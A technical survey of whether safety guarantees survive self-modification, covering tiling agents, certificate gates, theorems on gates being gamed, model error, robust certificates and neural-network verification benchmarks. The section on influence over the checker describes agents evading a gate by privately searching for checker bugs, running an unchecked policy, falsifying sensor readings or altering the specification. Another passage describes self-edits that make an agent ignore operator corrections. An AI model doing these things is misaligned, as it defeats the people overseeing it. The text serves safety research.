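An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ with added axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because its axioms include the principle that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent has only T₀ and can no longer approve a successor this way.

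An agent that starts with a higher theory still runs out of theories, only later. If it starts with T₁₀₀₀ and rewrites itself once a day, it runs out in less than three years. Each version can also prove less than the one before, although a self-improving agent should be getting more capable.

Trusting successors more freely, the obvious remedy, creates a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, so it is fine to do nothing now. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. They call this the *procrastination paradox*.

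An agent that uses standard set theory presses the button, because the Löbian obstacle stops it from proving that waiting is fine. A good solution therefore has to let agents approve safe rewrites but not endless delay.

Trusting a successor is easier for safety claims than for claims that something will eventually happen. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of proof systems that prove only true statements. Each can trust the next on claims of the form "for every time t, some property holds up to t", provided that a computer can check the property for each t. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". "The state stays in the safe set" has the same form if the environment is computable. "Someone eventually presses the button" does not, because it is a claim about some time rather than every time.

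An agent that uses this sequence can justify any number of rewrites. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions two similar constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which the power of the proof systems never falls below a level chosen at the start. Fallenstein and Soares extend the approach to total utility in which later steps count for less and less. The agent can then compare two choices over every finite period and add an upper limit on the utility that might follow.

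These results cover only one kind of claim, about an environment that a program could in principle compute exactly, and they require the agent to have a formal description of that environment. Fallenstein and Soares call a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

### Unknown horizons and probabilistic trust

*Parametric polymorphism* replaces the countdown from T₇ with an unknown number κ. The agent's goal is that the world stays safe for at least κ steps, and after each step its successor has one step fewer to guarantee. According to *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent can always approve its successor. It never learns anything about κ, so it never discovers that it can no longer trust its successors. The agent does not rule out being inconsistent after step κ, but its goal covers only the steps up to κ.

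This is an awkward basis for an indefinite guarantee, because the agent's goals don't extend past an unspecified date. If the agent's axioms are true whichever number κ stands for, an outside observer may be able to take a proof of safety for κ steps as a proof of safety for any number of steps. The agent cannot draw this conclusion itself.

Agents might also replace proofs with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning but, as Demski and colleagues note, he did not derive a positive tiling result from it. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Fallenstein later showed that this system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. A computer also could not run it.

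*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The classical argument for probability theory is that anyone who violates its laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Logical induction requires only that nobody can easily exploit its probabilities, because a bookmaker who has worked out more consequences of the same facts can always win bets. The rules of logical induction give it good properties when it reasons about itself.

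Demski and colleagues explain why this does not yet produce a tiling agent. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent that decides by its initial beliefs would act on arbitrary ones. The inductor also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any time, and a statement listing all of the agent's current probabilities is much longer than any statement that has a probability so far. The agent therefore cannot yet assign a probability to being in its current state of belief. Demski and colleagues sketch additional conditions that they conjecture would be enough.

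### Recent tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues' own theorems concern *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain (100 − 10)/2 = $45. Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that decides by what it now knows refuses. Before the toss, that agent would want to rewrite itself into one that pays, so its decision method is not reflectively stable. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

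The first theorem covers a version of UDT that chooses its entire policy at once. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification therefore has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The theorem has two limits that matter for safety. First, "never strictly prefers" allows indifference, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will leave its code alone. Second, the proof assumes that the agent could already behave as the modified version would, and a safety filter removes this ability. The effort-saving agent cannot apply u = 0 at x = 1 while the filter is on, but could do so after removing it. The theorem therefore covers the agent's way of making decisions, but not a constraint that others impose on it against its goal.

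Another reason Demski and colleagues find this first theorem unsatisfying is that an agent that fixes its entire policy in one computation never has to trust a later decision. They prefer a version of UDT that chooses one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does better to choose red, although green both times pays more. A tiling theorem has to assume that such cases don't arise, because otherwise the agent would have a reason to rewrite itself.

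In their most realistic theorem, the agent knows only the rule by which it will decide, not which actions will result. Under further assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. These include that each self-modification changes only one response and doesn't trigger another modification. The agent must also know how good its best action will be before it knows which action that is. They compare this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you find it, and admit that it almost defeats the purpose. They present the results as mathematical sketches and expect even the next round of theorems to be "woefully unrealistic".

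### Certificates that need no trust in the successor's reasoning

The obstacle arises because an agent has to trust whatever its successor will prove. An invariance certificate can remove the need for this trust if the gate tests the certificate's condition directly.

Suppose the gate accepts a new k only if it lies between 0.2 and 2.2. T proves with ordinary algebra that every such k keeps the state in the safe set. By reading the gate's code, the agent can also prove in T that the gate accepts no other values. Therefore any successor that keeps the gate will stay in the safe set forever, whatever values of k it chooses. This argument doesn't depend on what the successor can prove, so it holds even if the successor chooses k by methods the agent cannot follow or has contradictory beliefs. The successor can also use T to prove the same about its own successor, so the proof system does not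 get weaker from one generation to the next and the chain of successors can continue indefinitely.

A safety filter works the same way, because it calculates the next state from the proposed action, regardless of why the policy chose it. A box of certified weights also works this way, as long as T proves once that every network in the box is safe.

A gate that accepts any policy with a proof in T of its safety, as in re-certification, is more flexible. But an agent that wants to approve a successor with this gate has to prove in T that every policy with such a proof is safe, and Löb's theorem blocks a general proof of this. A person outside the system can instead believe that T is sound without proving it in T, and this one belief covers every later version.

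Some changes to the gate are also harmless. If the agent wants a gate that runs faster, or one that accepts only k from 0.5 to 1.9, it can prove in T that the new gate accepts nothing the old one would have rejected, so the old argument still applies.

The obstacle returns when the agent tries to add an axiom to T to prove more policies safe. To approve the addition, it would have to show that everything provable with the new axiom is true. This would imply that T is consistent, which T cannot prove unless T is inconsistent. Logic also cannot determine whether an axiom about the physical world is true, such as one stating that the growth factor is still 1.2.

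*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* considers restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. If the agent could not rewrite the gate or its axioms, it could change everything else without having to prove that T is sound. The drawback is that the gate could never adopt a better proof system. Even a fixed gate has a separate limit, since Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic procedure can judge every possible change correctly.

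A proof that the gate is sound also gives the agent no reason to keep it. The effort-saving agent could prove in T that the state will leave the safe set if it removes the filter. It would still remove the filter, because its goal does not depend on the state. The designer has to give the agent a goal that favours keeping the filter, or ensure that none of its actions can alter or remove the filter.

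## Whether a guarantee can hold for an agent that can rewrite its own checker

A gate that tests a certificate's condition keeps a system safe through any number of updates, as long as the gate works correctly and stays in place. Researchers disagree about how much such a gate helps when the agent can rewrite its own code or tailor its proposals to the gate. Several papers from 2026 present theorems on the limits of automatic checking, and some conclude that no one can certify a system that keeps changing itself. The main reply is that a gate can reject any update it cannot prove safe. On this view, the agent can stay safe, though the theorems limit how much it can improve.

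### A candidate that does the opposite of what the gate expects

Moser and colleagues model an agent as a program, and an update as a proposal to replace program p with program q. A gate is a program that reads p and q, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the update. They use a simple quality score, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. An update is an improvement if q scores higher than p. They prove that no gate is both sound and complete for this score.

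Suppose such a gate existed, and let p be a program that outputs 0. Let q be a candidate that runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and then does the opposite of what the decision implies.

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate is not sound.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. It is better than p, so the gate is not complete.

The candidate needs access to its own code, and a theorem of Kleene guarantees that such programs exist.

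The proof assumes only that the score depends on what a program does and that some program scores higher than another, so it also covers safety. In the example x' = 1.2x + u, let q be a controller that runs the gate on its own code, then uses k = 0.1 if the gate accepts it and k = 0.7 if not. A sound gate must reject q, but q is then safe because it uses k = 0.7.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their proof builds on classical results. Rice's theorem (1953) already implies that no program can decide a non-trivial question about behaviour for every program. The new proof adds a specific candidate that exploits the gate, which they treat as a formal model of an agent gaming its evaluator.

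They also examine several ways around the theorem. One is to require only that the gate pick an improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. This fails if the list consists of copies of p and one program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise.

Random choices do not help either. Suppose a gate always finishes, accepts each improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts any other change with probability at most 1/3. It can toss only finitely many coins for each candidate, so a deterministic program could run through all the outcomes, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept when it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist. The statistical gate of Wu and colleagues is consistent with this result because it limits wrong acceptances without guaranteeing that every improvement is accepted.

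Keeping the gate secret stops an agent from building the troublesome candidate on purpose, but the candidate still exists. The agent may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from earlier ones. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, since that gate is no longer a program.

### A measured score that rises while the true score falls

A gate can be sound and complete if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps T and the agent submits a limited number of candidates. The gate can then run each candidate for T steps and compare the results. The candidate that defeated the earlier gates would have to run this gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it would run out of time and score 0.

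But the gate now measures a substitute for the true score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. The table shows their construction for ten tasks.

| Version | Correct within the time limit (measured score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
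| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the agent fast on one task but unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly. The gate does not detect the loss because the agent used to give those answers after the time limit. No candidate in the chain refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. They leave open how fast the two scores can drift apart if the agent adapts to that schedule.

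Safety tests that simulate a limited number of steps, like the forty-step test that k = 0.1 passed, have the same blind spot, but an invariance certificate does not.

### A claim that only unchanging systems can be certified

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the most sweeping negative claim. It argues that no verifier for an unchanging system can be sound, complete and tractable (with a running time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size). A complete check is possible in a single finite environment, but in the worst case it belongs to a class of problems for which most computer scientists expect no fast method. No algorithm can perform a complete check across all finite environments at once.

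The certificate methods in earlier sections already give up completeness, so this result does not affect them. Gumbau Mezquita lists shields and proofs attached to code among the workable compromises.

The paper models self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into its successor. The theorem assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes that a program that never returns an output is unsafe, and that its successor is too. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the next update will preserve its safety status. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because keeping the same status after the next update is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

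The theorem rules out a single method that is right about every program, but still allows proofs about particular ones. It therefore does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that lasting certification is available only to a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and which is therefore no longer general. For example, suppose a program counts as safe if it always answers 1, 2 or 3, and each update swaps the answers 1 and 2 and turns every other answer into 0. The theorem's conditions hold, since a program that always answers 3 is safe and its successor is not. But a program that always answers 1 will alternate between 1 and 2 with each update, and a one-line proof shows that it stays safe forever.

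The paper also acknowledges that its theorem may no longer apply if the designer restricts updates to a small set of permitted changes. Requiring every policy to satisfy a common certificate is one such restriction, and it can still leave infinitely many policies to choose from.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI system that checks the first must be at least as general as the first, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. A weaker supervisor that looks only at finitely many answers is easy to fool, because a system can answer those questions correctly and others wrongly. This is true of a test suite, but a proof checker reads the proof and the code, and checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one. In the example, a gate that compares k with 0.2 and 2.2 is sound and complete for that family of controllers, however capable the agent that proposes k.

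According to the paper, checking also takes time, so a new version that starts work at once will run uncertified for a while. The developer can avoid this by keeping the old certified version in control until the check is finished.

### Safety rules inside the agent's own code

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, study programs that read their own code, simulate it for a limited time, evaluate the result and output a modified version. According to their theorem, such a program can become any other program through a finite series of modifications. They infer that no safety rule written into the source is certain to survive. An evaluator that vetoes changes to the rule cannot guarantee its survival, because the evaluator is also part of the source. Unconditional protection therefore requires outside enforcement by hardware, a separate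 runtime system or an institution, somewhere the program cannot write.

The proof shows only that being in the source does not by itself make a rule safe, not that a program with a working gate will ever lose the rule. By the paper's definitions, the modifier and evaluator stored in a program determine its next version, so each program has only one possible sequence of later versions. A program whose modifier returns the code unchanged never reaches any other program. To reach a chosen target, the proof replaces these components with a modifier that tries every text in turn and an evaluator that accepts everything.

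Suppose an agent has permission to write anywhere in its own code, but the code only ever changes k, and only after checking that the new value lies between 0.2 and 2.2. The check then stays in place as long as the machine runs the code correctly, which can be proved by induction like any other invariant. A safety rule can therefore remain intact in the agent's own source code if someone can prove that no part of the program will overwrite it.

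That proof is easy for an agent that only adjusts k, but much harder for one whose neural network decides which files to edit and which commands to run. The proof would have to cover every decision the network might make, and any change to the network would require a new proof.

The best argument for an external checker is that it stays intact under every policy, including one that would try to remove it, if none of the agent's actions can alter the memory that holds it. The designer then needs a proof about the checker and its access controls, both of which can be small and stay the same while the agent changes. Wu and colleagues make the same separation with their protected verification layer. Zhang and colleagues call human oversight the only such boundary at present, but they do not explain why read-only hardware or a separate computer could not also serve.

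### What a sound gate gives up

Moser and colleagues accept the main point of the reply. Their theorem shows that no gate can be both sound and complete, but a gate that rejects everything is trivially sound. A gate that requires a proof in a fixed, sound system, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, is also sound and more useful, but they show that it misses infinitely many real improvements, as measured by their score.

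A sound gate, meaning one that never accepts an unsafe controller, must reject some safe ones. Take a controller with unlimited memory that uses k = 0.7 while running some other program in the background, one instruction per control step, and switches to k = 0.1 if that program ever finishes. Starting from x = 0.5, the system stays in the safe set forever exactly when the background program never finishes. A gate that judged all such controllers correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

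The loss is small in this case, because the developer can delete the background program and submit only k = 0.7. None of the theorems shows that useful improvements usually lack a provably safe version, or what share of improvements a sound gate would miss.

Rejecting an update preserves safety only while the current policy is still safe. Suppose a heavy load raises the growth factor from 1.2 to 3.5. The safe range of k becomes 2.5 to 4.5, so a gate that still enforces 0.2 to 2.2 rejects every policy that would make the system safe again, and can cause the failure it was meant to prevent.

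### Influence on the checker, its inputs and its specification

Even if the gate's design is sound, an agent that cannot rewrite the gate may still be able to undermine it in operation.

One weak point is a bug in the checker. Suppose it lets through one unsafe candidate in a million. An agent submitting random candidates would need about a million attempts to get an unsafe one through, and the developer might notice the pattern. An agent with a copy of the checker can make those attempts privately and submit only the unsafe candidate that passes. Keeping the checker's code secret therefore has some value if the checker makes mistakes, but the developer of a sound checker could publish it.

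The agent may also control the gate's inputs. It could submit one policy for checking and run another, unless the gate itself installs the version it has checked. It could also falsify measurements. In the weak-motor example, the hand-over was safe only within |x| ≤ 0.5, so if the agent can make the sensor show x = 0.4 when the true value is 0.8, a correct gate will approve an unsafe switch.

The third route is through the specification, which defines safety for the gate. If the agent can change the safe set from |x| ≤ 1 to |x| ≤ 2, the gate will accept a policy that holds the state at 1.5. The agent could also alter the world model. If the growth factor is recorded as 1.0 instead of 1.2, the permitted range of k becomes 0 to 2, and the gate accepts k = 0.1. The proofs would be valid, but only for the altered safe set and the altered model.

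The reply therefore works only if the agent cannot alter the checker, the measurements, the specification, or the mechanism that ensures the policy that runs is the one that passed the check. Read-only memory protects the checker's code, but it does little to protect a sensor in a room where the agent can move things, or a specification that people revise on the agent's advice.

### Updates that make an agent harder to correct

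An agent can also satisfy an intact specification and lose something the specification leaves out. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies an agent that edits itself only after proving that the edit immediately raises its utility. Its utility increases with how well it fits current data and includes a small bonus for having a larger family of models to choose from. If the agent can always enlarge the family slightly without fitting the data worse, it can always prove that doing so raises its utility, so it never stops enlarging the family.

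The drawback is that the agent can no longer learn reliably. If a family of models is flexible enough to fit any possible answers to 1,000 questions, finding a model in it that fits the correct answers gives no assurance about the next question. Wang and colleagues prove that worst-case guarantees for learning from a limited number of examples survive self-modification if and only if the flexibility of all the model families the agent can reach stays below a fixed limit. The result still holds without the bonus, although the agent then has less reason to cross the limit.

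One proposed gate accepts an edit only if the new version reduces the error on separate validation data by a set margin and its model belongs to a family whose flexibility is below a cap. With a stated probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error. This guarantee does not weaken as edits accumulate, because the designer fixes the family before seeing the data and one error bound covers all its members.

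*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a later position paper by the same team (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), applies this to human oversight. It calls an agent teachable if it can still absorb corrections after any permitted series of self-modifications. In one example, a learner responds to both task rewards and human corrections, but its self-edits gradually shrink the weight on corrections towards zero. The learner still performs well on its task, so tests of current behaviour reveal little of this change. The paper does not claim to have validated its list of such failures on deployed systems.

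These results are about learning and do not show that an invariant set fails. Worst-case learning guarantees are demanding, and large neural networks often learn well without them. The results matter for safety because a certificate may need repair. Suppose an edit keeps k = 0.7 but makes the agent ignore its operator. A gate that checks only k would accept the edit. If wear later raises the growth factor to 1.8, switching to k = 1.5 would keep the agent safe, but the operator could no longer make that switch.

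The designer can add "the operator can still set k" to the specification, just as "filter on" became part of the state in the earlier example. This works for a direct command, but nobody has an equally precise formula for "still learns the right lesson from feedback", so a gate cannot prove that an update preserves that property.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The mathematical questions are the easiest to settle. Moser and colleagues report that they formalised their three main theorems in Lean 4, a proof checker. These don't include their results on randomised gates and falling scores, but those proofs are short enough to check by hand. Gumbau Mezquita's paper is a single-author preprint, and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues is part of a preprint mainly about introspection in language models. Formalising both results would test the two inferences that fail above. One goes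 from "no method works for every program" to "no changing program can be certified", and the other goes from a program's own modifier to one that the proof puts in its place.

How many safe improvements a sound gate rejects is an empirical question. Researchers could collect many proposed updates, use slower independent methods to identify the safe improvements, and count how many of those the gate accepts. They would then repeat this for larger systems and later generations. If the accepted share holds steady, the gate's incompleteness is tolerable. If it falls towards zero, the gate in effect stops the system from changing, and Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion would be right in practice even though the proof fails.

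In another experiment, developers could give a capable agent the gate's full source code and reward it for getting an unsafe update accepted. Independent auditors would examine every update the gate accepts. Each success would reveal a fault in the checker, its inputs or its specification. A long run without successes would be less conclusive, since a more capable agent might find a fault that this one missed.

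## Whether the model of the world stays true, and how large a system has been certified

Even a sound, tamper-proof gate checks each policy against a world model. Every method that promises safety indefinitely assumes that this model, or a bound on its error, also stays valid indefinitely. No proof can establish that, because it is a claim about the physical world. In addition, most published proofs cover systems far smaller than the ones people worry about.

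### How learning takes a system outside its model

Early measurements are a good guide to later behaviour when the policy is fixed, because it tends to keep visiting the same states, but a learning policy goes to states that nobody has measured.

Suppose the true system is

x' = 1.2x + 0.5x³ + u,

but the engineers collected all their data under k = 0.7, with the state never beyond 0.2. In that range the cubic term is at most 0.004, so x' = 1.2x + u looks like a complete description, and x² looks like a common certificate for every k from 0.2 to 2.2. The learner then moves to k = 0.3 to save effort. From x = 0.5 the model predicts that the state shrinks by 10% a step. In fact it grows, slowly at first, and leaves the safe set on the ninth step. Under k = 0.7 the same start would have been safe. The gate checked the update correctly, and the old policy had never given anyone a reason to notice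 the missing term.

The statistical model of Berkenkamp and colleagues has wider error bars farther from the data, so their method would probably have rejected k = 0.3 if the true dynamics were as smooth as the designer assumed.

A policy can also change its surroundings. When drivers follow a routing system's advice to take quiet streets, those streets become busy, and the traffic model the system learned from goes out of date. More data from the past would not help. AI agents can depart from the model of their environment even more abruptly. In 2026, agents under evaluation acted outside the environment that their testers had assumed.

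### Adaptive control as an earlier test

Control engineers faced this problem with *adaptive controllers*, which adjust their own gains while running to handle a machine whose exact parameters are unknown. By about 1980, theorists had proved that several such controllers stay stable however long they run, provided that the equations describing the machine have the right form and only the numbers in them are unknown.

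Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when the model's form is slightly wrong. In the designer's model in their example, the output y changes at the rate −y + 2u. Setting u = −ky makes the rate −(1 + 2k)y, so y falls to zero for every positive gain k, and y² is a common certificate for all of them. The actual machine also has a fast component that settles within a fraction of a second and hardly affects slow movements. With it, the loop is stable only for gains below about 17. Above that, the loop oscillates about 2.6 times a second with growing swings.

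The adaptation rule raises the gain k when the output y misses its target. In a simplified version with a target of zero, k rises at a rate proportional to y², so it never falls. Without disturbances, y goes to zero and k settles. But a small persistent disturbance keeps y away from zero, and k rises slowly until it passes 17. The controller performs well until then, so the operator gets no warning. Rohrs and colleagues saw this kind of drift in simulations with a sinusoidal disturbance.

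The certificate in this example covers every positive gain, so it placed no limit on adaptation, which moved the controller into the region where the model was wrong. Later designs stop adapting when the error is no larger than the expected noise, or they cap the gain. The cap is an early form of projection onto a certified region. The first remedy requires the size of the noise and the second requires the gain limit of 17, and the proof provides neither.

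An adaptive controller was one of several causes of a fatal accident in 1967, although the mechanism was only partly the same. The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, had a control system that adjusted its own gains in flight. According to NASA's history *Hypersonics Before the Shuttle* (Jenkins, 2000), the system began a sustained oscillation as the aircraft came out of a spin, which prevented it from reducing the gain as the air grew denser. The aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. An electrical disturbance and the pilot's loss of heading had come first.

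### Certificates that tolerate a bounded error

One remedy is to prove the certificate's condition with a margin for model error. In the model x' = 1.2x + u, the policy k = 0.7 gives a next state of 0.5x, so the safe set |x| ≤ 1 stays invariant even if an error moves the next state by up to 0.5. This tolerance is 1 at k = 1.2 and zero at k = 0.2. An update can therefore reduce the tolerance to zero while keeping the proof valid, unless the gate requires a minimum. Inside the safe set the cubic term above is never larger than 0.5, so a minimum tolerance of 0.5 covers it. A gate with that minimum would have accepted k from 0.7 to 1.7 and rejected k = 0.3.

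*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) applies this idea to neural networks. Its certificate V is both a Lyapunov function and a barrier function, and it must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches its goal. In the robust version, V must fall for every next state within a distance δ of the predicted one. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance and falls by at least ε at each predicted step, the certificate tolerates any δ below ε/L.

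A flatter certificate therefore tolerates more error, and one of their training methods caps L. A second requires V to fall by an extra L × δ, and a third searches for the worst next state during training and corrects V there. They tested all three on an inverted pendulum with two state variables and a docking task with four. The table gives the largest per-variable error in the predicted next state for which a verifier could still prove the guarantee.

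| Training method | Pendulum | Docking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certificate | 0.0015 | 0.0094 |
| Cap on L | 0.0084 | 0.0172 |
| Extra fall of L × δ | 0.0033 | 0.0156 |
| Search for the worst next state | 0.0078 | 0.0131 |

The guarantee has no time limit, and the error may vary from step to step as long as it stays below the bound. With the cap used for the pendulum, the formula ε/L alone gives a bound of only about 0.0012. Checking the trained network directly gives the larger bound of 0.0084.

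Wang and colleagues ran the controllers from 10,000 starting states while an adversary chose the errors. With errors of up to 0.01, the pendulum reached its goal safely in 39% of runs with the ordinary certificate, 70% with the cap and 89% with the worst-case search. The capped version succeeded every time at 0.008, just inside its certified tolerance. Random errors of up to 0.05 caused no failures under any method, so testing with random noise alone would have made all four controllers look robust.

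The worst-case search generalised poorly beyond the errors it had trained on. In the docking task, with adversarial errors of up to 0.05, it succeeded in 17% of runs, compared with 34% for the ordinary certificate and 83% for the cap.

The paper lists its restriction to errors in the state as a limitation, because a real system may also have faulty observations or actuators that do not carry out commands exactly. A change in the dynamics counts as an error in the state if it moves the next state by less than δ everywhere, but someone still has to establish that it does, including in states the learner has not yet visited. Proving safety for all errors up to 0.0084 still requires assuming that the model is wrong by no more than 0.0084, though that is much easier to believe than that the model is exact.

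### Estimating the error while the system runs

A fixed tolerance has to cover the worst conditions the system will meet, which makes the controller cautious even in normal operation. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the model's error as the system runs. Their example is an aerial vehicle that picks up a payload or flies into wind. They note that transferring a control barrier function's guarantee to a real robot "requires high model fidelity", and either change makes the model inaccurate.

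The method trains a neural network online to predict the disturbance and uses *conformal prediction* to turn the network's past errors into an error bar for its next prediction. If 95 of the last 100 predictions were off by less than 0.02, the next one probably will be too, as long as it resembles the earlier ones. Like an adaptive shield, the safety filter allows more actions as data arrive and the error bar narrows.

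The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes limits on how quickly the dynamics and the trajectory can change. A sudden gust or a snapped cable could violate those limits. Each error bar also has some chance of being too narrow, so an indefinite guarantee would need a limit on the combined chance of error.

Certificate repair, as in the work of Lv and colleagues, can handle only changes that someone has already detected, such as a new obstacle.

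### Testing a claim about the model

Researchers can test whether bounds on model error deserve trust, though no experiment can show that a bound will hold forever. They would publish the bound and the failure probability in advance, then let a certified system keep learning on real hardware for months. An independent team would change the load, wear down parts and alter the surroundings within the declared limits. If the system left its safe set more often than the stated probability allows, the method for setting bounds would be at fault.

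A second test would deliberately exceed the limits and measure whether the system detects the change while its backup controller can still recover. This test matters more for the indefinite horizon, because over a long enough time some change will probably exceed any practical bound. If detection nearly always came early enough, it would be credible to guarantee that the system stays safe until the model fails and then stops safely. An indefinite guarantee would mean little in practice for a learning system if detection often came too late, even if the proofs were sound.

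### The largest networks with a proof

An annual competition is the best measure of what verifiers can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property that the outputs must have for all those inputs, and a time limit. A tool scores by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it. The benchmarks included 553 networks and 3,618 problems. The table shows the best tool's result on four of the benchmarks.

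| Network | Weights | Inputs | Inputs that the proof covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | small pixel changes to given images | 18 of 18 proved |
| Predictor for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | loads near a given profile | 62 proved, 6 refuted, 1 unsolved |
| Neural safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | every state in a bounded region | 6 proved, 6 refuted |
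| Lyapunov function for a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | random bands of states inside a level set | 68 proved, 12 refuted |

The networks in the first row are tens of thousands of times larger than those in the third because the property proved about them is much weaker. A proof about the image classifier shows that its label stays the same when particular pixels of one picture change slightly, so each new picture needs a new proof. An invariance certificate has to meet its condition in every state of the region, and the verifier has to check a network that contains the policy, the certificate and the dynamics together.

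Half of the twelve safety certificates in the lower rows were invalid. The benchmark contains versions from before and after fine-tuning, so this does not measure how often finished certificates fail, but it shows why training a certificate does not prove safety. The quadrotor problems replace the vehicle's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, so that the verifier has simpler functions to handle. The proof therefore covers only the approximation. It would need a separate bound on the approximation error before it applied to the original equations, let alone to a real quadrotor.

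Only two of the competing tools proved any of the quadrotor problems, although the network has 275 weights.

One benchmark includes two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Both are image classifiers with two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, and the next best reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all problems with a findable counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose a tool that claims false proofs. ACT was penalized for wrong answers on two other benchmarks, so its result needs confirmation. Nobody has a comparable proof for a full-size language model. Scrivens's experiment with 7.6 billion weights, as explained earlier, had no valid proof.

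### Why state variables matter more than weights

Neural networks of this kind are built from *ReLU* units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each unit therefore divides the inputs into two regions, and within any region where no unit switches between these two behaviors, the network is a linear function that a computer can check easily.

The number of such regions can grow quickly with the number of state variables. A single layer of 100 units can divide a two-dimensional state space into at most 5,051 regions, and a six-dimensional one into at most about 1.3 billion. Deeper networks can have many more.

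Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, enumerate these regions in parallel and test the Lyapunov conditions in each, using the exact smooth dynamics rather than the approximation in the quadrotor benchmark. They also prove that verifying a Lyapunov function of this type is *co-NP-complete*. One state where the condition fails is enough to disprove an invalid certificate, but no short proof is known to exist for every valid one, and most computer scientists expect that some cases will always take impractically long to verify. This applies to the worst case, and the VGG-16 result shows that real problems can be much easier, because good verifiers bound many regions at once instead of visiting each.

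Published proofs still concern systems with few state variables. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) verifies a controller that levitates an iron ball, a system with three state variables. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) designed the training to account for the verifier's search. Their largest example, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane whose controller does not see the full state, also has few state variables. On this example, verification was more than 11 times faster and the certified region 164 times larger than with the previous best method.

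*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) shows the effect of increasing only the number of variables. Its test system is a ring of units, each influenced by its neighbour, with every variable allowed between −1 and 1. The first two result columns give the share of the allowed states in the certified invariant region. The last column is a calculation for comparison, giving the share inside the largest ball that fits within them.

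| State variables | Standard linear controller | Learned controller | Largest ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.45% | 86.88% | 78.5% |
| 4 | 22.40% | 30.47% | 30.8% |
| 6 | 4.31% | 6.06% | 8.1% |
| 8 | 0.55% | 0.85% | 1.6% |

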